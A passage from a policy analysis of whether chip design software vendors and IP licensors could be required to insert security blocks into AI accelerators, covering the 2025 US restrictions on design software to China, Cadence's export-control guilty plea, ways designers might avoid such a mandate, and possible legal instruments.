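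The calculation optimistically assumes that every designer complies, including those in China. Old chips could also remain in use even as their share falls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales by January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier developers typically trained on more than 100,000 H100s, so the chips already sold could fill about 150 clusters of that size. Companies that expected a rule might also buy extra chips before it took effect.

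*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that chips without attestation would remain in use for a long transition, and recommends ownership tracking and inspections to limit smuggling. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may have to be replaced, but they also describe devices that could monitor existing chips from outside, by intercepting the data between them or measuring their power use. These devices also need more development, though some could be fitted to existing data centres. They and firmware updates are the main ways to reach hardware already in use, and neither depends on EDA vendors or IP licensors.

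## What happened when the US restricted design software to China in 2025?

In late May 2025 the US government told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that they needed licences to supply chip design software to China. All three cut off Chinese customers within about a week. The government lifted the restrictions on 2 July, as part of a deal in which China agreed to resume exports of rare earths. The vendors showed that they could withhold their software quickly, but the restrictions did not require them to influence what customers put in their chips, as a security-block mandate would.

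### Controls before 2025

Earlier US controls on design software covered particular companies or technologies. In April 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, banned US companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, with products including EDA software, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal exports. BIS lifted the ban three months later, after President Trump had intervened during trade talks with China and ZTE had agreed to pay $1 billion. In May 2019 BIS added Huawei to the Entity List, which names organisations that nobody may supply with US goods, software or technology without a licence. Huawei has stayed on the list.

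In August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created a control aimed at design software itself. It covered software specially designed to develop chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The control took effect on 14 October. In its announcement, the bureau called these transistors key to reaching 3 nanometres and below, and said they could improve military as well as commercial chips. Few chips used them at the time, and even TSMC's 3-nanometre process has an older type of transistor, so Chinese companies could still buy most of the software they needed.

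### The letters of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence of a much broader restriction, which Cadence described in a regulatory filing reproduced by TipRanks, a financial news site. Cadence now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer EDA software and technology in categories 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere. BIS said it had found an unacceptable risk that such products would go to a military use in China.

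The two codes are Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to sort products. In BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, which settled a separate case that summer, 3D991 covers EDA software and 3E991 covers semiconductor design technology, including IP blocks. BIS controls both for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters normally need a licence only for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Until the letters arrived, the vendors could therefore sell these products to most Chinese customers without a licence. The letters covered both the tools and the licensed designs, the two things that a mandate might work through.

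An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it, without a published rule. Ignoring one is a breach of the export regulations, according to *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, a note by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. BIS had typically used these letters to restrict specific items for specific buyers or destinations. Kirkland & Ellis call the May letters a novel use because they treated China itself as the risk and covered every company there. BIS had sent Nvidia a similar letter in April about the H20, an AI chip the company designed for the Chinese market.

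The legal basis was probably section 744.21(b) of the export regulations, which deals with military end uses. Cadence's summary does not name the section, but a letter sent to Enterprise Products Partners, an American pipeline company, and dated the same day does. That letter concerns ethane and butane, but its wording is otherwise nearly identical to what Cadence described.

### How the vendors cut off access

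Early reports conflicted with company statements. Chinese news outlets wrote on 28 May that Siemens had to halt EDA support in mainland China, and Reuters and the Financial Times added that Cadence and Synopsys had received similar notices. TrendForce's *US Rumored to Order EDA Giants to Halt Support in China* (2025) reported that Synopsys's chief executive had told analysts the company had received no notice, and that a Cadence executive had said support for Chinese customers had not changed. Cadence's letter was already several days old by then.

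Synopsys received its own letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year (Synopsys, 2025). Caixin Global (2025) reported that customers in mainland China could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens' Calibre that day, but could still download Synopsys's software for a short time. On 30 May, Synopsys told its staff in China that it read the new restrictions as a broad ban on selling its products and services there. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the company was blocking sales and deliveries and taking no new orders until it had more guidance.

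Synopsys also closed its online support portal to Chinese customers, according to the news report *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions*. The ban also applied to people working in China for foreign companies. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, since BIS can approve applications case by case, but none of the vendors seems to have kept selling while waiting for a decision.

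Chinese customers could keep using software already installed on their own computers, but the letters prohibited updates, patches and other services, according to Kirkland & Ellis. A longer cut-off would have done more damage, because customers could not have renewed their fixed-term licences.

In mid-June Synopsys resumed some sales in China. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), citing Reuters, says the company sold some hardware and IP to existing customers but still withheld its main EDA tools. The product categories may explain the difference. BIS puts some EDA hardware in a third category, 3B991, which Cadence does not mention in its account of the BIS letter, and some EDA products are in none of the numbered categories.

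### The exchange for rare earths

China had suspended exports of rare earths and related magnets in April, in retaliation for new US tariffs. NTD's *US Lifts China Export Curbs on Chip Design Software, Ethane* (2025) reports that China's exports of rare-earth magnets to the United States fell from 967 tons in January to 272 in April and 51 in May, which disrupted carmakers, aerospace companies and military contractors. Washington responded by restricting exports of EDA software and ethane, and by suspending licences for jet engines for a Chinese airliner and equipment for Chinese nuclear power plants.

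President Trump and President Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, and officials from both countries met in London soon afterwards. On 27 June China's commerce ministry published details of the framework the two countries had agreed on, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). China would review and approve export applications for controlled goods, and the United States would cancel some of its restrictions. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the United States would lift its measures "in a balanced way".

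BIS withdrew the EDA restrictions on 2 July and wrote to ethane companies the same day. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Lifts Export Curbs on EDA Software to China* (2025), citing Bloomberg, says the relief depended on Beijing keeping its promise to speed up approvals for critical minerals. Synopsys expected to restore full support for Chinese customers within three business days. The restrictions had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys.

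### What the July letters lifted

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all announced the end of restrictions or the return of full access, and none mentioned a limit by manufacturing process. Their statements contradict some trade websites, which say that Chinese customers regained access only to software for older processes. Cadence said in a filing, quoted by TipRanks, that BIS had rescinded, with immediate effect, the licence requirements in the 23 May letter. Synopsys (2025) said the same of the restrictions in its own letter. A Siemens spokesperson told Export Compliance Daily (*BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*, 2025) that the company had restored full access to software and technology in both 3D991 and 3E991.

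The older controls remained, which may explain the confusion. Vendors still needed a licence for gate-all-around software and for customers on the Entity List. In its July letter to Enterprise Products, BIS warned that withdrawing one requirement did not remove the company's other obligations under the export regulations. BIS had fully lifted the new restrictions, which returned Chinese customers to their position on 22 May.

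In October 2025, after China announced wider controls on rare earths, Trump again threatened restrictions, saying that the United States would limit exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He dropped the plan after meeting Xi at the end of the month. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not appear to have published a new control on design software since then. Its latest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, and the rule's summary does not mention EDA software.

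Both American vendors still treat export controls as a risk. Synopsys (2026) assumed the controls would not change further when it set the targets it published in August.

### Effects on the vendors' revenue

Cadence publishes China's share of its revenue each quarter, so the effect on its sales there is fairly easy to follow. The table combines figures from Cadence (2025) with later ones from *Cadence Design Systems (CDNS) Q3 2026 Earnings* (Pham, 2026). The last column is total revenue multiplied by China's share. Cadence rounds that share to a whole per cent, so the results could be off by several million dollars.

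| Quarter | Total revenue | China's share | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | $1,061 million | 12% | $127 million |
| January–March 2025 | $1,242 million | 11% | $137 million |
| April–June 2025 | $1,275 million | 9% | $115 million |
| July–September 2025 | $1,339 million | 18% | $241 million |
| July–September 2026 | $1,633 million | 16% | $261 million |

The restrictions covered more than five weeks of the second quarter of 2025. Cadence's revenue from China fell by about $22 million from the previous quarter, but growth elsewhere more than made up for it, and the company raised its forecast for the year to 13% growth. In the third quarter, its revenue from China more than doubled. Over the two quarters, that revenue totaled about $356 million, compared with roughly $273 million if both had matched the first quarter of the year.

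This was more than the company had expected. In Cadence's *CDNS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked whether China would stay at around 9–11% of revenue, and chief executive Anirudh Devgan said the share should be similar or a little lower. Some of the rebound probably came from delayed orders, and some may have come from customers who bought early because they feared another cut-off, but the two can't be separated using Cadence's figures.

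The effect on Synopsys is harder to measure. Siddiqui's *Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice* (2025) puts China at roughly 12% of the company's annual revenue but does not cite a filing. Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025) reported that Synopsys shares fell more than 10% in two days at the end of May. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reported that the shares rose as much as 6% on 3 July, after the restrictions ended.

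The larger fall in Synopsys's share price came in September, when the company reported revenue for the quarter that included the restrictions. Revenue was $1.74 billion, up 14% from a year earlier but below the $1.77 billion that analysts expected. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025) attributes the fall to the restrictions. Synopsys gave several causes for its weak IP sales. Converge Digest lists the disruption of new chip designs in China first, followed by problems at a major foundry customer. The restrictions clearly hurt Synopsys, but how much is unknown.

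There is no comparable figure for Siemens EDA.

### Cadence's guilty plea

Less than four weeks after the restrictions ended, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break earlier export controls. The case concerned sales between 2015 and 2021 to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university. BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 because it used American components in supercomputers that the US government linked to nuclear weapons research.

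Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to NUDT under the customer name Central South CAD Center. The customer database listed a nonexistent address on "Beiya Road" that closely matches the university's campus address on Deya Road. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the head of sales in China warned colleagues by email in May 2015 to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Cadence employees installed equipment on the campus, and university staff downloaded software and IP from the company's website.

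The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) lists 56 violations for these sales and loans, worth $45.3 million. Most of that value was hardware, while IP made up $10.8 million and separate software sales $2.6 million. Cadence agreed to criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and civil penalties of more than $95 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the net total was $140.6 million, about three times the value of the sales. The plea agreement still needed a federal judge's approval.

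The case is a warning about relying on vendors to police their customers. Cadence's American legal team stopped sales to the account only in September 2020, more than five years after the US added NUDT to the Entity List, although employees in China, who earned commission on their sales, had known of the account's link to NUDT for much of that time. Even then, Cadence agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a chip designer with close ties to the university. Finding out whether a customer had connected a security block properly would be much harder than knowing who the customer was, which was all that Cadence had to do in this case.

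In a smaller part of the case, Cadence had stopped dealing with Huawei, the Chinese foundry SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron after each was added to the Entity List, but gaps in its systems let them keep downloading software. BIS treated the downloads as violations, although the companies never received the licence keys needed to use most of the software. Vendors can therefore control access better through keys than through downloads. A vendor could also refuse to issue new keys to a designer that broke a security-block rule, provided it learned of the breach.

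### Leverage or a bargaining chip?

The 2025 episode can be read as proof of how much power the vendors give the US government. BIS stopped three companies, one of which has a German parent, from supplying China by sending a few letters, without a new law or even a published rule. NTD, citing Chinese state media, says the three companies had more than 70% of China's EDA market, and it expected a long restriction to hamper Chinese chip design significantly. China then agreed to a deal that included lifting the restrictions.

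Strong evidence supports the other reading, that the restrictions were meant as bargaining leverage. Reuters reporters Somasekhar and Freifeld wrote that the United States imposed them after accusing Beijing of slowing rare earth shipments. BIS gave the same military reasoning in its letters on ethane, a raw material for plastics, as in those on chip design software. It is hard to believe that BIS found the same military danger in both on the same day. It also withdrew both sets of restrictions together, without saying that either risk had diminished.

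These readings are compatible. The US government could trade away the restrictions only because China wanted them lifted, so they did give it leverage. But nobody can say how much of that leverage came from EDA, because the same package also restricted exports of ethane, jet engines and nuclear equipment. China had leverage too. It did little more in return than restore exports it had recently cut, and on 1 July US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that rare-earth shipments had not yet returned to their pre-April level.

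When the US also restricted ethane exports to China, the American supplier Enterprise Products warned that such actions "rarely hurt the intended target and often backfire" (Blum 2025, *Trump-supporter CEO calls out administration's ethane export ban to China*), though the company had sales to protect. The EDA restrictions ended so soon that the costs were modest on both sides, but shares in Chinese EDA companies jumped when the restrictions began (Yicai Global, *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*).

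For a security-block mandate, the fact that the US bargained over the 2025 EDA restrictions matters more than the leverage they gave it. Those restrictions lasted less than six weeks, while a mandate would need to stay in place for years. A vendor can restore access to software in days, but a missing circuit can't be added to a finished chip. If a government suspended a mandate for a few months during trade talks, any chip that reached tapeout in that time could lack the block for its whole working life. Designers might also postpone compliance if they expected the next deal to remove the rule.

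### What a cut-off can show about a mandate

Cutting off supply is much simpler than what a mandate would require of vendors. A vendor controls its own downloads, licence keys and support staff, and can confirm from its own records that it has stopped supplying a customer, without looking at the customer's designs. The NUDT case suggests that vendors can fail even to cut off supply when their employees hide the customer's identity.

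A cut-off could still serve as the penalty for breaking a mandate. A government might allow vendors to supply only designers that declared their chips had an approved block, and order them to withdraw licence keys from any designer that lied. Vendors responded quickly in May 2025, which suggests they would carry out such an order. But somebody else, such as a foundry or an inspector, would have to detect the lie. Withdrawing the keys would also end any influence the vendor had over that designer's future chips.

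The episode is also weak evidence of how a threat to cut off design software would work against the companies that design most advanced AI chips. BIS used export controls against customers in China, which supplied around a tenth of Cadence's revenue at the time. Nvidia, AMD and the large American cloud companies do much of their design work in the United States, where a sale of software is not an export. The Americas provided 49% of Cadence's revenue in the quarter of the restrictions. Vendors would have far more to lose from cutting off these American customers, and a government would have more to lose if the customers' next AI chips were late.

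Forty days was also too short to show whether a designer could manage without the vendors. An advanced chip takes many months to design, and teams could keep using the software they had installed. Synopsys's remark about disrupted chip designs suggests that some Chinese projects did not start on time. There is no public evidence that any company abandoned a chip, redesigned one or accepted a new condition on its contents to regain access. BIS did not offer such a condition, and asked only for rare earths from the Chinese government in return.

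## Could chip designers avoid vendors that built in a mandatory block?

A designer that needs TSMC to make an advanced AI chip could not realistically avoid Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA today. A designer in China that uses a Chinese foundry has more alternatives, and the leading Chinese AI chip companies are already cut off from American tools. For everyone else, deleting the block from the design would usually be easier than replacing the software that added it. Designers would still have reasons to look for other suppliers, especially outside the United States.

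### Why designers might want to leave

In 2025 China reacted strongly to a suspicion that an American chip contained remote controls. Fortune (2025) reported that on 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track the company's H20 chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator demanded supporting documents and an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", meaning hidden ways into the chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The regulator does not appear to have published any evidence of a backdoor.

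American politicians had given China some reason to worry. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, had told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and soon afterwards argued against adding any. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company called a built-in kill switch a permanent flaw that attackers could exploit, and said it would damage trust in American technology. It accepted open software for tasks such as diagnostics and performance monitoring, provided the user knew about it and agreed.

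Nvidia has since moved closer to what Foster wanted. Foster says the company's representatives told him privately that they could build the location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act, a pending bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not described it as a way to turn chips off, so the requirement is consistent with its opposition to kill switches. The requirement fits less well with the idea of consent, since these customers can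 no longer decline.

It is hard to say how much the backdoor dispute reduced demand. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, particularly for government work. But Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, regardless of any security concern.

A mandatory block in design software would be more intrusive than anything China suspected in the H20. A Chinese company can decline to buy an Nvidia chip, but the block would go into chips that the company designed for itself. Some customers are already leaving, though mostly because they have to. Kundojjala and colleagues report that Synopsys's revenue from China, excluding Ansys, fell 22% in fiscal 2025. Synopsys's management said that companies it could not sell to were turning to local suppliers.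 But Cadence's sales in China have grown since the 2025 restrictions, even though those restrictions gave customers a reason to find substitutes. Chinese designers seem to keep buying American tools while they can, but none has yet had to accept a circuit required by the American government as a condition of using them.

The best reply to this objection is to make the block open. If a vendor published the RTL and firmware, as the Caliptra project does, customers could check that the block contained no hidden functions and build it themselves. That would probably reassure a company that mainly feared spying, but it would not satisfy one that objected to the block's stated purpose. A Chinese cloud company, for example, would not want a foreign regulator to be able to withhold its licences, even if it could inspect the code. Customers would still need to know who held the signing keys and whether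 the finished chip matched the published design.

### Why the foundry matters

How easily a designer could avoid the established vendors depends partly on who will make the chip. A TSMC customer could use less common tools early in the design process, but would have to use the established vendors' tools for sign-off.

Chinese foundries have less reason to enforce an American rule. SMIC, the largest, is already on the US Entity List. It could accept layouts checked with Chinese software, and its relationship with the US government gives it no reason to turn away a customer that had removed a security block.

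Several of the best-known Chinese AI chip designers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads, are on the Entity List. In late 2024 the US government also told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, which left them dependent mainly on SMIC. A mandate on American vendors would therefore miss the companies that US officials worry about most, unless those companies were using American software despite the restrictions.

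### Keeping an old version

A designer might try to keep using software from before the mandate. This was once fairly easy because customers bought permanent licences, and many stopped paying for updates during downturns and kept using the version they had. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, the vendors replaced most of these licences with fixed-term ones between about 2005 and 2015.

Existing contracts would still give some companies time to design chips without the block. Richardson and Aarne's *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls* cites estimates that EDA contracts last one to three years, though these were already several years old. Kundojjala and colleagues put the time from RTL to tapeout at 12–24 months for chips at 7 nanometres and below. A company with three years left on its contract could therefore finish at least one chip design, and perhaps start another.

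Old software would be of little use for the chip after that. Each new process adds design rules and electrical effects that earlier versions cannot model, and the foundry also revises its rules for existing processes. For a designer of advanced AI chips, keeping old software would delay the mandate's effect by about one product generation. The delay would be longer for a company that stayed on the same process for many years, as Chinese designers may have to.

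### Unlicensed copies

AI hardware policy researchers Richardson and Aarne considered three explanations for how Huawei had designed a 7-nanometre chip in 2023 despite US controls on chip design software: piracy, gaps in the rules, and purchases through intermediaries. They thought piracy was the least likely.

Their main reason was the process design kit, which foundries update often. The Chinese industry writers whom Richardson and Aarne cite say that an update includes a check of the customer's software licence. Foundries generally support only the latest kit, so a designer with an unlicensed copy would produce a layout that no longer matched the foundry's current rules, and a foundry that cared about licences would notice. Richardson and Aarne estimate that kits change about once a month on average, ranging from every few weeks to every three months. A pirate would have to break the protection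 repeatedly, especially for newer processes, whose kits change more often.

They conclude that individuals can probably pirate tools only for 28-nanometre and older processes. A company with Huawei's resources might be able to pirate tools for newer processes, but would risk lawsuits in foreign markets where it sells products. The estimates rest on a few online posts, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The general argument is more convincing because it matches what foundries and vendors say about how closely they work together.

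All of this protects the vendors only where the foundry checks for a licence. It is a serious obstacle at TSMC, but a Chinese foundry could supply its process design kit without asking about an American licence, and a designer that sold only in China would have less to fear from foreign courts.

A copy of the new software would also add the mandatory block. To avoid the block, a designer would have to disable the part of the software that adds it, or copy an older version and accept its limits.

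### Intermediaries and customer checks

Richardson and Aarne think that intermediaries are the most likely route around export controls. Someone can set up a front company in days, while the authorities can take years to close it. BIS had too little money to keep up, and its staff relied on databases that "crash routinely", according to a think-tank report that Richardson and Aarne quote. They also doubt that earlier EDA controls did as much damage as analysts believed. Those controls always came with restrictions on hardware. When Huawei lost access to design software in 2019, it also lost American processors and TSMC's manufacturing.

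A front company can buy software that the real customer is barred from buying, but it would be less useful against a mandate. If every copy of the software adds the block, the front company gets the same version as everyone else. Using one would work only if the government exempted some customers, which it probably would, since few people want a licensing circuit in products like washing machines. An AI chip company could then get the exempt version through a business that claimed to design something else.

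Legitimate intermediaries would also make customers harder to check. Broadcom, Marvell and the Taiwanese firms Alchip and GUC hold EDA licences on behalf of clients that want custom chips, so an EDA vendor may know very little about the client even if it knows the design house well. Besides checking who signed the contract, the vendor would need to ask who the chip was for and what it would do.

Some analysts want to move design software entirely to the cloud, where the vendor would stream it to customers and verify their identity. Richardson and Aarne expect this to make licence sharing and heavy use from China easier to spot. All three large vendors already offer cloud versions, but they also offer versions that run outside the cloud. An industry expert told Richardson and Aarne that cloud access alone would not stop a determined customer with false documents, and that inspectors would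 also need to visit sites. The vendors also have a financial reason to overlook warning signs.

Richardson and Aarne saw a stronger case for cloud checks on software for gate-all-around transistors, because few companies were designing chips with them. Samsung was the only foundry with such a process when they wrote. TSMC has since begun making 2-nanometre chips with these transistors, so the same policy would now affect many more companies, including the largest designers of AI chips.

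Cloud-only software would make a security block harder for the vendor's customers to evade, mainly because the vendor could replace old versions for everyone at once. The vendor could also search each design for the block, if customers allowed it. But a Chinese company's designs might then be stored on servers under American jurisdiction, which would give it another reason to leave.

### Chinese design software

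Of these options, only switching to Chinese tools would permanently free a designer from American vendors. The largest Chinese vendor is Empyrean, which a team of 40 formed in 2009 from the remains of an earlier state-backed project. *创业故事* (2026), a company profile in the newspaper Securities Daily (证券日报), describes how Empyrean released a complete set of tools for analogue circuits in 2011 and adapted them for flat-panel displays in 2014. Empyrean now has more than 90% of the Chinese market for display design tools.

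AI accelerators consist mostly of digital logic, where Empyrean is weaker. Its digital design flow still seems incomplete, although 中财网's *华大九天打通EDA全流程 韬定律加速国产替代* (2026), a short item on a Chinese investor site, claims that the company has "basically" completed a domestic one. Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, told Securities Daily that some tools were still in development. The company's recent deals target gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation, according to *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026). In one of these deals, Empyrean plans to buy control of Easy-Logic, which improves digital circuits after synthesis, for about $32.9 million, according to *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026). Empyrean would have less need to buy these parts if its digital flow were finished.

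Recent coverage gives few details by manufacturing process, and the older figures measure different things:

| Claim | Process | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Empyrean, as described by Richardson and Aarne | 28 nanometres | A complete flow |
| Huawei and its partners, 2023 | 14 nanometres and above | A set of domestic tools |
| Empyrean, before its 2022 stock-market listing | 5 nanometres | Circuit simulation only |

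A vendor with a simulator that works at 5 nanometres may still be unable to take a large chip from RTL to tapeout at that process, because the designer needs tools that work for every step.

Other Chinese companies cover some of the missing steps. Univista, founded in 2020, is strongest in verification and also sells test-insertion software and interface IP. Empyrean and a regional investment fund recently set up Xinyusi to build tools for the early stages of digital design. But Liu says China has more than 100 EDA companies competing for a limited market, and he expects them to merge. A designer that assembled a flow from several small vendors would have to make their products work together, a problem the three large vendors have spent decades on.

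Empyrean's sales do not yet suggest a rapid switch to Chinese tools. Its revenue grew by 13% in the first half of 2026, to 566 million yuan (roughly $85 million), which is about the long-run growth rate of the EDA industry. Synopsys earned about 29 times that half-year revenue in a single quarter. Liu explains that Empyrean wins customers with specialised tools for problems that their existing software handles badly. Many of its customers therefore probably use Chinese and American products side by side.

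For now, a Chinese company designing a large accelerator for SMIC's 7-nanometre process would probably struggle to do all the work with domestic tools, but this might not be true for long. On Ansari's timetable, a new on-chip mechanism adopted in 2027 would not be widespread until the 2030s, which would give Chinese vendors at least five years to improve their tools. A mandate would also bring them customers who now prefer American software.

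Before TSMC's customers could switch to Chinese design software, the software would have to improve, and TSMC would have to give the Chinese vendor early access to its process data and certify the vendor's tools. TSMC has little commercial reason to do this while its largest customers are satisfied with their current tools, and the US government would probably object.

### Open-source tools and RISC-V

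Free design software exists for most steps between RTL and layout. Yosys performs synthesis, and OpenROAD places and routes the result. Anyone may change the code, so a government could not rely on these programs to add a block, and no vendor could withdraw access to them.

Engineers have used the open-source OpenROAD software for chips on processes down to 12 nanometres, but the leading AI accelerators use far more advanced processes. The largest obstacle is again the foundry, because volunteers cannot publish software that contains TSMC's confidential design rules, and TSMC does not accept open-source programs for final sign-off at its newest processes. A company could write private extensions under a non-disclosure agreement, but it would then have to maintain its own design software. Open-source tools look more useful for universities, small chips and older processes. A Chinese foundry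 that shared its data widely could make these tools more capable in China.

RISC-V would let a designer avoid a condition in Arm's licences, but not a block that EDA vendors inserted, because most commercial RISC-V processors are designed with the same American tools as Arm processors.

RISC-V is already a practical alternative to Arm for the small processors inside an accelerator. Replacing the Arm host processor beside the accelerator would be harder, but it is becoming easier. In 2025 Nvidia said it would make CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, work with RISC-V host processors.

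### Building the tools in-house

The companies that can best afford to develop their own design tools mostly buy them instead. Kundojjala and colleagues report that a large cloud company used Cadence's complete digital flow for the first AI chip whose design it controlled from start to finish. Synopsys said in 2025 that an American cloud company had taped out a 2-nanometre test chip using only Synopsys software. Google has developed AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges the large blocks on its accelerators, but AlphaChip replaces only one task in the design flow, and commercial programs do the rest.

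In-house design software makes sense when it gives a designer an advantage, such as a smaller or faster chip. Avoiding a security block would be a poor reason to rebuild synthesis, routing and timing analysis, because the same engineers could edit the block out of the RTL in much less time. Only a government or a company that feared losing the tools altogether, as Huawei did, would have good reason to pay for a full replacement.

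Designing circuits in-house is a more realistic way to avoid these vendors, because the largest AI chip companies already design many of their own circuits and could refuse a licensor's terms without changing how they work.

### Are AI agents weakening the vendors' hold?

AI agents can now write RTL, run design software and revise a circuit after reading the results. So far this has brought the incumbents more business. Chip designers had used Cadence's Cerebrus, which tries many versions of a layout automatically, in 180 tapeouts by early 2023 and more than 1,000 by early 2025. Synopsys said in 2024 that customers who added its AI features paid about 20% more when they renewed. Kundojjala and colleagues explain that an AI tool may run hundreds of design attempts, each using credits the customer has bought, and that such features can multiply a project's credit use by three to five.

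The latest products continue this pattern. Cadence plans to charge for some AI agents as if they were additional engineers. 中财网's *AI+EDA全流程突破 华大九天国产替代加速* (2026), from the same Chinese investor site, reports that Synopsys and OpenAI are jointly developing a chip design model. In both cases the agent operates the vendor's existing software, so a customer that relies on the agent becomes more dependent on the vendor.

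Chinese vendors are also using AI agents to catch up. PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026) reports Empyrean's claim that agents cut one design task from four weeks to one. Empyrean's competitors are getting faster too. Agents could help Empyrean more than Synopsys if they let a small team write the tools Empyrean lacks, but Empyrean is still buying other companies, which suggests that it does not yet expect agents to do this.

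The effects will probably vary by type of supplier. IP licensors that sell digital blocks as RTL look most exposed, because an AI agent that can write and verify a memory controller gives customers an alternative to buying one. Suppliers of finished analogue layouts, such as the physical layer of a memory interface, are safer because their designs depend on measurements from real silicon, which agents cannot get without having a chip manufactured.

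Among the EDA tools, synthesis may be easier to replace than sign-off. The equivalence check lets a designer test a new synthesis tool's output without trusting the tool, but the only check after sign-off is the chip itself. A sign-off mistake can require a new production run, which Kundojjala and colleagues estimate would cost $50–100 million and cause a delay of 6–12 months. The foundry also has to share confidential data with the toolmaker and certify its software, and cheaper programming does not change either requirement.

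If agents make good synthesis tools cheap, a mandate that relied on synthesis software to insert the block would become much easier to avoid. Designers could choose a program that doesn't insert it and still use Siemens' Calibre to satisfy TSMC's requirements. This could happen well before chips with the block made up most of the world's supply.

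## What law could oblige the vendors to act?

No law in the United States, the EU or the UK appears to require EDA vendors or IP licensors to put a security block in their customers' chips. The US government could probably use export law to make a block a condition of some foreign sales, but it would need a new statute to do the same for domestic sales. The closest bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, covers exported AI chips and would require almost nothing of the vendors.

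| Instrument | Who would be bound | Do existing powers suffice? | Does it reach domestic sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on export licences | The vendor, and its foreign customers through their promises | Probably, in the US | No |
| Screening by foundries | Foundries and packagers | Probably, with a new rule | Partly |
| Chip Security Act | Mainly companies that design and export AI chips | No, Congress must pass it | No |
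| A broader statute | Anyone the statute names | No | Yes |
| Public procurement | Companies that sell to the government | Mostly | Only sales to the government |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Companies that sell digital products in the EU | Not for a block that serves a regulator | Yes, within the EU |

### Conditions on export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to an export licence, and it already does so for AI chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an exporter must show that a qualified laboratory in the United States has tested a sample of the chips, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to American customers, and that the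 buyer has physical security and a way to screen out unauthorised remote users.

BIS could write a similar condition for design software or IP. For example, it might allow Synopsys to supply a foreign customer only if that customer promised to put an approved block in every AI accelerator it designed. Most foreign buyers of ordinary design software need no licence, so BIS would first have to impose a licence requirement, as it did by letter in 2025. It would also have to connect the condition to national security or foreign policy, the purposes for which Congress gave it these powers. That would be fairly easy for a block that detected smuggling, and harder for one that measured training runs in an allied country.

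Export controls are harder to apply to cloud software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has historically not treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export. This holds only if the user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. A rule adopted in November 2026 narrows this position for computing power. Moving design software to the cloud might therefore help vendors monitor their customers while weakening BIS's legal authority over the sale. Installed software is a simpler case, especially since BIS clarified in December 2024 that its controls cover certain keys for software tools.

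Even a well-drafted condition would miss Nvidia, AMD and the American cloud companies when they buy software for use in the United States.

### Which government can reach which vendor

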